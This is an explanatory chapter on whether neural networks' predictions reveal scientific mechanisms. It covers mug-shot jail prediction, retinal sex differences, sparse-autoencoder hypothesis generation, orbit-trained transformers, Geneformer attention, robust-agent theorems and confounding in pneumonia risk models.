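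### What a faithful explanation leaves open

A gene list passes all these tests if it changes when the weights are randomized, beats mean expression in the replacement test, stays similar across equally good networks and includes the planted gene. Passing them is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the network relies on those genes.

None of the tests shows whether the genes cause cancer. Grundy found that the gene sets linked to the classifier mostly reflected the tissue a tumour came from, not processes specific to cancer. Liver tumours often express the albumin gene because they grow from liver cells, which make albumin anyway. So albumin, like the barometer, could be a good predictor that doesn't affect the outcome.

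## Putting the pattern into words that people can test

A faithful explanation may still be a heat map or a list of numbered internal features, from which a researcher can't tell what to look for in a new data set. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, argue that a pattern has to be put into words because people do the generalising in science, and they can only generalise what they understand. If all we know is that one set of defendants is more likely to go to jail than another, we can't say anything about defendants elsewhere. If we hypothesise that skin colour affects jailing, we can test whether it also affects police decisions, and whether that effect is weaker at night, when skin colour is harder to see.

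People can read their own ideas into whatever the network produces. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblots that psychologists ask people to interpret. Many ideas will also fit a few examples by chance. Suppose faces have 1,000 independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half of all people, and only one of them determines whether a judge jails someone. A researcher compares five jailed defendants with five released ones. An irrelevant trait separates the two groups perfectly with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, so on average about two of the 999 irrelevant traits will fit as well as the one that determines the decision.

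### Predicting jail from a mug shot

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. They wanted to find out what influences judges, whereas the earlier comparison of judges with an algorithm measured how well each predicted defendants' behaviour. The data came from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. The network learned from 22,696 cases, and the main results come from 9,604 cases involving other defendants, of whom judges jailed 23.3%. The researchers set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings were similar in those cases.

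Using only the mug shot, the network reached an AUC of 0.625. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. The face alone accounts for (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45% of the fuller model's improvement over guessing, or about 27% by R². Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points, although that comparison includes all defendants, not just the extremes.

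The network might just have rediscovered known influences. To check, the researchers paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone and for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, four traits that psychologists had already linked to how people judge faces. Other people saw two defendants of the same sex, race and approximate age and guessed which one the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time. These ratings and guesses, together with age, race and sex, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained 19.5%.

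The unexplained variation could have been error, so the researchers also looked at the judges' actual decisions. Accounting for all the known factors reduced the coefficient on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62. The network had evidently detected something else in the faces that was related to jailing.

### From morphed faces to named traits

A heat map could not identify the pattern. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age affects almost all of it. A heat map also doesn't show how a region would have to change to alter the prediction. Comparing real photographs is not much better, since any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

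The researchers therefore created pairs of artificial faces. They trained one network to generate mug shots and another to distinguish these from real ones, which pushed the first to produce realistic faces. A computer then changed a generated face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, using only faces the generator could produce. In one example, the prediction ranged from 13% to 41%, while the face otherwise changed as little as possible. The researchers first tried this method, called morphing, on age. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

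Ludwig and Mullainathan asked online workers to interpret the jail pairs, because their own expertise might have supplied the answer. Each of the 54 workers saw 50 pairs, guessed which person was more likely to go to jail, and learned after each guess whether it matched the network's ranking. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs, so the pairs contained a difference that people could learn to see. The workers then described that difference in their own words. Three assistants who did not know the findings grouped the answers, and nearly 40% of the workers had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

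Viewers might agree only because they share a stereotype about who goes to jail, so another 343 workers rated real mug shots for grooming. The network did predict a lower chance of jail for better-groomed defendants, but grooming explained only 2.5% of the variation in its predictions. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the ratings were noisy. Two workers' ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of just 0.14, and averaging about 11 ratings per photograph in the main test reduced the noise but did not eliminate it.

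To look for a second trait, the researchers matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and a similar skin tone. They trained a new network on the matched cases, where neither trait could help it, and made new morphs. This time, about 22% of viewers' comments described a fuller, wider or rounder face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges jailed defendants with either trait less often:

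| Trait | Gap in jailing between top and bottom quarters | Fall in jailing per rating point | The same, after accounting for known factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 5.5 points | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Heavy-faced | 7 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |

Controlling for the known factors hardly changes the result for heavy-faced defendants. It nearly halves the result for grooming, probably because well-groomed people also tend to look more competent, and leaves it just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

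Fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not seem to know about either trait. When the researchers asked what judges base their decisions on, the staff mentioned nothing about appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The two traits and all the known factors together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest may be noise, and some may reflect traits that further rounds would identify. But viewers can only name concepts they already have, so the procedure would miss a pattern that requires a new concept.

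### Testing the traits with randomly morphed faces

Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that matter to a judge, such as having more money. The traits still predicted jailing after the researchers controlled for drug arrests and for raters' impressions of each defendant's mental health and social class. These controls are crude, because nobody can reliably judge mental health from a mug shot.

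Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore randomly morphed artificial faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, and randomly gave each face a charge and a criminal record. Online participants chose which of two defendants they would jail if they were the judge. They more often jailed defendants with worse criminal records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They also more often jailed defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Changing grooming affected their choices about as much as a change of 4 percentile points in predicted rearrest risk, and changing facial fullness as much as a change of 6.

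Faces were paired with records at random, so a defendant's income, confidence or manner of speaking can't explain the result. The experiment supports the claim that appearance itself can influence a decision of this kind. The evidence that the named traits were responsible is weaker, because morphing a face to look better groomed may also change something else, such as how healthy it looks.

The experiment doesn't establish how real judges behave. The participants had no legal training, heard no lawyers or police, and sent nobody to jail. Real judges might ignore faces when they have better information, or might rely on faces more when they have only a few minutes for each case. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle whether the traits affect actual jailing decisions.

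### Sex differences in retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference that would let them do the same. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result. Later networks scored lower but well above chance. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, report an AUC of 0.93 on held-out British photographs and 78.6% accuracy on 252 photographs from an eye hospital elsewhere. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes another network with an AUC of 0.80.

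Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what the difference was. They trained a network to classify photographs of healthy eyes as male or female, and it reached AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 on two held-out sets. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, but these maps were weak evidence. The team made them partly with guided backpropagation, which can highlight sharp edges even in an untrained network, and the vessels and disc have sharp edges. The team also altered photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more sharply outlined disc.

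Delavari and colleagues treated these pictures only as a source of ideas. They turned two impressions, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, into 14 measurable predictions. They tested all 14 on 100 new images, then retested those that passed on another 400, correcting for the number of tests.

| Prediction for men's eyes | Number of predictions | First 100 images | Next 400 images |
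|---|---|---|---|
| Greater total vessel length, more branches, more junctions | 3 | passed | passed |
| More area covered by vessels in the upper quarter on the temple side | 1 | passed | passed |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 1 | passed | passed |
| Larger optic disc | 1 | passed | failed |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quarter on the temple side, and in the centre | 2 | passed | failed |
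| Smaller vessel-free zone in the centre | 1 | passed | failed |
| Brighter optic disc, sharper disc edge | 2 | failed | not retested |
| More vessel coverage overall, and in the two quarters on the nose side | 3 | failed | not retested |

The sharper disc edge was one of the most consistent impressions from the altered photographs, but it failed the first test. Researchers who looked only at the pictures could easily have reported it as a finding. The network may still use the disc edge, since these measurements compare men's and women's eyes and do not test the network.

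A longer network of vessels usually has more branches and junctions, so the five surviving predictions are not five separate discoveries. All 500 new images came from one hospital in Vancouver, and some of the 367 patients contributed more than one. Treating images from the same patient as independent makes the results look slightly more certain than they are.

#### Teaching ophthalmologists to see the difference

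Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to use the new signs. Twenty-six ophthalmologists saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. At first they were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance or than a group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, or roughly 17 percentage points based on the spread of their scores before training.

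The improvement is large, but the descriptions may not have caused it. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, and feedback alone can teach people to tell images apart, as it did for the viewers of the morphed faces. A third group that practised without the presentation would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

#### Limits from other retinal studies

Other studies agree that the retina contains information about sex, but disagree about where. The network of Korot and colleagues identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes in the outside photographs, but in only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the central spot of sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues suggest their network relied on the fovea. But disease could also have lowered its accuracy by making the photographs unusual. Also, the two measurements that Delavari and colleagues made in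 the central retina were not confirmed.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that heat maps for women with diabetic eye disease highlighted the centre of the retina, while those for men highlighted the disc and outer vessels. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require measurements on new images, as in the Vancouver study.

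Even a difference that replicates may have a simple explanation. Researchers on the Japanese island of Kumejima combined measurements from retinal photographs into an index of how male or female an eye looks. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examines how this index relates to body height and eye length. Either could matter, since men are taller on average and eye length affects how the retina looks in a photograph. Another paper from the project, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the specific features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

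### Hypotheses written by language models

For text, a language model can do the naming. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present HypotheSAEs, which works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the embedding of each text into a few active internal features.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from these features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains, such as 20.
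3. For each remaining feature, a language model reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes what distinguishes them. It does this three times. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature when a second language model applies it to 200 texts.

Movva and colleagues also prove how accurate a description must be. Take an outcome between 0 and 1, and let the gap be the difference in its average between texts with and without something. Then

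|gap for the description − gap for the internal feature| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of two shares: the fraction of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and the fraction of texts activating the feature that fit the description. q is the share of texts that do not activate the feature or the share that do not fit the description, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of texts and has a gap of 0.20. If m is 0.9 and the description also fits 10% of texts, the limit is 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, so the description must have a gap of at least 0.09. If m is only 0.7, the limit is 0.33, so the description might not predict the outcome at all, even though it fits most of the examples.

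The team generated 20 hypotheses for each of three data sets: news headlines and their clicks, restaurant reviews and their ratings, and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. A language model then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. A hypothesis held up if it still helped to predict the outcome alongside the other 19, at a significance threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 held up, 15 in each data set, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. For instance, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer.

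The success rate depends on how many hypotheses researchers request. When the team generated 100 for the speeches, 33 held up. Of those, 28 still helped after it accounted for phrases that earlier researchers had linked to each party.

The team also tested HypotheSAEs on a problem with known answers, in which the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to one of five topics. It identified two topics exactly and described the other three slightly too narrowly or too broadly. One description covered highways in New York State, when the topic was roads across the north-eastern United States.

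Testing hypotheses on held-out texts is still a limited check. These texts came from the same collections, and a language model decided which of them fitted each description, so human readers might get different results. A hypothesis can also predict well without being informative. One of the other methods produced the hypothesis that bad reviews express disappointment with the overall dining experience, which predicts the rating well because it is almost a restatement of the rating.

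The headline data come close to supporting a causal claim, because the website randomly showed each visitor one of two headlines for the same article. Any difference in clicks within a pair was therefore due to the headlines, apart from chance. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the named trait may not be the one that affected clicks.

Later work extends the approach. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) responds to disappointing results from sparse autoencoders elsewhere by arguing that other methods may be better for concepts a researcher already knows, while autoencoders are especially useful for finding unknown ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoders to describe how chatbots differ, and finds, for example, that Grok-4 asked users for more context far more often than GPT-5. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured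 Data* (2025) recommends generating many hypotheses and testing them all together, which suits a method that can propose hundreds.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers choose other variables, such as the policy area of a speech, to account for when selecting features. This can reveal patterns the original method would miss. Suppose a way of speaking is 10 percentage points more common among Republicans in debates on taxes and 10 points more common among Democrats in debates on defence. If both subjects are equally common in each party's speeches, the overall difference is zero, and only a search within each subject will find the pattern.

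## Judging whether accurate prediction shows knowledge of the mechanism

A pattern that people can state in words and confirm on new cases may describe what happens without explaining what produces it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity, a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gravity is the mechanism, meaning the process that generates the data.

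If a network predicts very well, must it have found the mechanism? One might expect so, because the mechanism fits every case and training rewards accuracy. But other rules can fit every case in the data too. Imagine a weight bouncing on a spring, with its height measured six times per bounce:

1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, …

Two rules can predict the next height of a weight bouncing on a spring, measured six times per bounce. One subtracts the previous height from the current one, which is the spring's law of motion for measurements at this spacing. The other repeats the height from six measurements earlier. Both are always right as long as nobody touches the weight, so held-out data from undisturbed bounces can't distinguish them. But suppose someone hits the weight when its height is 0.5, so that the next height is 2 instead of 1. For the measurement after that, the law of motion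 correctly gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the copying rule gives 0.5.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could predict accurately without learning the mechanism. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained the network to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from earlier ones. Its R² was above 0.9999 on systems not used in training.

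They then studied how the network extrapolates. A small data set leaves the answers for new cases open, so a network has to fill the gap with its own tendencies, which researchers call its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should rely on the state when it learns a related task. The test has three steps:

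1. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, in which the answer is a simple function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means training it a little further.
3. Give every copy the same new orbits and check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on a model that received the true state directly. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

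They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which does not depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1). For the model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

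A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so its positions cannot reveal everything in Newton's formula. The comparison still seems fair, because the fine-tuning data included two true force values from each test system, which is enough to fix the effect of the masses and leave only the distance to vary. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m1/exp(r)).

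Their results for the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. After training on the moves of 20 million games, the networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. The fine-tuning test measures whether a network gives the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the team fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but left the legal moves unchanged, which is enough to predict a legal move.

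Fine-tuning changes the weights, however, so a network might fail the test even if it represented the force beforehand. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning overwrites such knowledge, and reports that a probe on an unchanged network recovered a force proportional to 1/r². But a probe can score well even on an untrained network. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), four of six untrained models passed the threshold the researchers had previously used. The fine-tuning and probe results are also compatible, because the orbit network may contain information about the force without relying on it when it learns a new task.

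### Supplying the missing assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three assumptions that physicists take for granted but the transformer lacked.

*Nearby positions are similar.* Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, random at first. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues fitted a probe to the trained lists, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances. In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that with V bins and D training values

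1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem.

*Small errors should not grow.* With ordinary numbers, each prediction became an input to the next, and errors built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. The network then predicted better than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

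*Only the recent past matters.* Even with both changes, the network did not represent the force precisely. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A planet's current and previous positions are enough to predict its next position, because its acceleration depends only on where it is now. Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could use, and fitted probes for the force and for the shape of the elliptical orbit.

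| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler would have done. Given only two positions, it seems to calculate a force. The ellipse gives better predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that represented the force less precisely.

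The result shows that a transformer's failure to find Newton's law depends on how people build and train it. The result is less helpful for finding an unknown law, because the choice of two positions relied on knowing that Newton's law needs two. The evidence that the transformer represents the force comes only from probes, on simplified data with a single planet and a fixed sun. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and the fine-tuning test would be one way to check this.

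### Networks that respond realistically to a disturbance

Another approach is to disturb the system, as in the spring example, and check whether the network's predictions change as the real system would. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather this way. Its forecasts rival those of physics-based models. They started from an artificially steady, time-averaged atmosphere and added a local disturbance. In four experiments unlike anything in its training data, the network produced realistic behaviour, including hurricanes and weather fronts. Hakim and Masanam conclude that it encodes realistic physics.

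The network's realistic responses to four disturbances are better evidence than a forecast score, because it could not have produced them by finding a similar day in the past. But they do not guarantee a realistic response to every other disturbance, and a network can reproduce part of the physics without the rest. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video generators on swinging objects. One, trained only on computer-drawn lamps, made the lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing given by the equation of motion. Another left an object hanging motionless at an angle of 60 degrees, as if there were no gravity.

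Predictions can also look right while breaking a basic law. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) found that the energy of objects in generated trajectories, which should stay constant, varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. The ratio may exaggerate how serious the error is, since the true energy barely varies, but it reveals an error that comparing positions might miss.

### Attention in gene-expression models

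Biologists want to use neural networks trained on gene activity in single cells to learn which genes control which others. One such network, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on about 30 million cells. Its attention heads are components that calculate how strongly each gene influences the processing of every other gene. Researchers often treat strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

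Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared these links with experiments that switched off one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed in activity. The experiments used two human cell lines, K562 (leukaemia cells) and RPE1 (retinal cells). The genes that changed count as the positive cases when calculating the AUC.

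| Score for each gene | AUC in K562 | AUC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between it and the switched-off gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the switched-off gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Its own variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Model using its mean, variance and share of zero readings | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The same model with attention added | 0.895 | 0.942 |

(The K562 figure for variance comes from 151 switched-off genes and the others from 280.)

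In K562 cells, attention did no better than a correlation calculated from a single data set. A gene's variance did much better than either, even though it is the same whichever gene the experimenters switched off and so contains no information about links between genes. Some genes vary a lot and react to almost any disturbance, and a score can reach a respectable AUC by ranking them highly.

In RPE1, attention clearly beat correlation because it was a better stand-in for simple gene properties. It still did worse than variance, and adding it to the model of simple gene properties raised the AUC by only 0.0001. When Kendiukhov compared genes that changed with genes that did not but had a similar mean, variance and share of zero readings, the AUC for attention fell to 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1. A researcher who had only compared attention with correlation in RPE1 might have concluded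 that the network had discovered regulatory links.

Kendiukhov then tested whether the apparently regulatory heads mattered. He ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not significantly reduce the AUC of 0.704, but switching off 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. This score therefore did not depend on the heads that best matched known gene regulation.

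These results concern only Geneformer's attention. Kendiukhov points out that the knowledge could lie in other parts of the network, and that he had no established method for finding regulatory links to confirm that his tests would detect them. A gene whose activity changed may also be several steps removed from the one that was switched off. Even so, the results are strong evidence against interpreting attention as showing which genes control which.

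### What robustness to interventions implies

There is also a mathematical argument that some successful predictors must have learned about causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) define an agent as any system that makes decisions to achieve a goal, which includes a network whose decisions are predictions. An agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

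The barometer from the beginning shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets each day on "storm" or "no storm" and wins if it is right. An experimenter holds the needle at low and, with probability s, also forces a storm. The agent knows s. Since the needle does not affect the weather, the chance of a storm is

s + (1 − s) × 0.16

A perfect agent switches its bet to "storm" when the probability of a storm passes 0.5, at s = 0.40. If the experimenter holds the needle high, the agent switches at the same point, so we can infer from its bets alone that the needle has no effect on storms. Holding the air pressure high moves the switch to s = 0.47, because the natural probability of a storm is then only 0.05. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct which variables influence which, and how strongly.

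A network trained on ordinary weather records would do badly at this game. It would have learned that storms follow half of all low readings, so with the needle held at low, it would predict a storm whenever s was above zero. At s = 0.1, that prediction would be right 24% of the time and the opposite prediction 76%.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of **local interventions**, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. These cover every variable in the environment, including ones the agent cannot observe.
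- The best decision must depend on the environment. An agent that can always make the same choice doesn't need to know anything.
- The agent's decisions must not change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since extended the result to agents whose actions do.
- The result covers almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

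Even then, the causal model includes only variables that affect the agent's success. It may also omit weak causes if the agent's regret is above zero.

Training on passive observations doesn't meet the first condition. High accuracy on held-out cases means low regret only while nobody intervenes. More observations of the same kind can't settle the causal direction either, as with the barometer. Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can produce a fully robust agent from such data without further assumptions. The theorem therefore does not imply that the orbit network or Geneformer learned a mechanism. Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit network on undisturbed orbits, and Geneformer learned from gene activity in cells without having to predict the effects of interventions.

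Success at a few other hospitals also falls well short of the condition. Richens and Everitt still expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes requires some causal knowledge. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

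*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results under weaker conditions. The agent may choose partly at random, and its regret has to be low only on average over a set of prediction tasks. If it can observe the whole environment and the tasks look far enough ahead, its choices reveal the approximate effects of its actions. They don't generally reveal what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. An agent could predict both recovery rates perfectly without knowing which is true.

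Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. The Othello networks are an example, since their training never penalised them for confusing two boards with the same legal moves.

### Interpreting the model or the world

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the orbit and gene-expression studies to argue that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*". If a network never learned to represent the mechanism, even a perfect explanation of the network cannot reveal it. They conclude that researchers have to encourage networks to learn mechanisms during training. Their proposed objective adds two penalties to the prediction error, one for complicated components and one for failing to reuse the same components across different systems. A network trained on many physical systems would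 then score better by learning one law of gravity than by learning a separate rule for each system.

The orbit experiments give this view some support, since limiting the network to two positions made it represent the force much more precisely, but the same limit also made its predictions worse. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system fully carries out their proposal and that larger predictive models might eventually learn mechanisms without it. They also mention successes with existing networks, such as sparse autoencoders that found known binding sites in models of proteins.

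Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see more value in studying networks that already exist. In their view, a mechanism found in a network is primarily a source of hypotheses about the world. The network's calculation may differ from the process that generated the data, so researchers need independent evidence, such as new measurements or experiments, before claiming that the two match. For example, a strong attention link between two genes in Geneformer would be a reason to switch off one gene and measure the other before adding an arrow between them to a diagram of gene regulation.

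The two positions disagree more about where to spend effort than about what counts as evidence. Changing how networks are trained makes most sense when the aim is a general law that should hold in conditions nobody has observed. For someone who already has an accurate network, searching it for hypotheses takes much less work, and those hypotheses can be valuable even if the network has not learned the mechanism. For example, a network that had learned only that planets move in ellipses would still have learned something true that Newton's theory had to explain.

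## Estimating a causal effect from observational data

A network that has found a pattern without its mechanism may still be good enough for the decision at hand. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. A forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Someone considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

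Most real decisions lie between these two. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. If X changes slightly, the payoff changes by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + ∂π/∂Y · ∂Y/∂X

The term ∂π/∂X is the value of the action X at a given outcome Y, so calculating it requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X is the causal effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂X is zero, because dancing is useless unless it brings rain.

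Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will soon die of something else. They trained a linear model on the insurance records of 65,395 older Americans who had the operation and tested it on another 32,695. About 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months afterwards, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. (The paper's text gives 56%, which doesn't fit its other figures.) A doctor can use this prediction without knowing what causes the deaths. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them, in which case prediction alone would not be enough.

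### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one data set, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a different method that produces readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

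Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was effective. The correlation between asthma and survival was real, so held-out data from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

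The project decided not to use the networks, because they had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

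Some invented numbers show what went wrong:

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Risk of death without it | Risk of death with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma (10% of all) | 90% | 20% | 6% |
| Without asthma (90% of all) | 20% | 12% | 4% |

Assume for now that nothing else affects both treatment and survival. Under the hospitals' current practice, the risks of death are

with asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%

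without asthma: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%

Overall, 27% of patients receive intensive care. If both groups received it at that rate, the risks would be

with asthma: 0.27 × 6% + 0.73 × 20% = 16.2%

without asthma: 0.27 × 4% + 0.73 × 12% = 9.8%

Asthma therefore goes with a risk 3.0 percentage points lower in one calculation and 6.4 points higher in the other. Both are correct answers to different questions, and a doctor deciding whom to admit needs neither of them:

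| Question | With asthma | Without asthma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of patients die under current practice? | 7.4% | 10.4% | −3.0 |
| What share would die if asthma did not affect who received intensive care? | 16.2% | 9.8% | +6.4 |
| What share would die if nobody received intensive care? | 20% | 12% | +8 |
| How many deaths per 100 patients does intensive care prevent? | 14 | 8 | +6 |

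A hospital forecasting next year's deaths should use the 7.4% and 10.4%. If nothing influences both asthma and death, the difference between them is also the total causal effect of having asthma when hospitals respond to it with more care. The 6.4 points measure how dangerous asthma is apart from that response. The doctor needs the last row, because admission is worthwhile for the patients it helps.

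Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would make the model less dangerous, but neither would estimate how much intensive care helps. Removing the term treats patients with and without asthma alike, and redrawing it requires the expert to know already how asthma affects the risk.

### Name the intervention and draw the graph

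To estimate a causal effect, a researcher first has to specify the intervention. Here it is intensive care, since a hospital can't decide who has asthma. The researcher also has to specify the alternative (an ordinary ward, or home), when treatment starts and how long to follow the patients.

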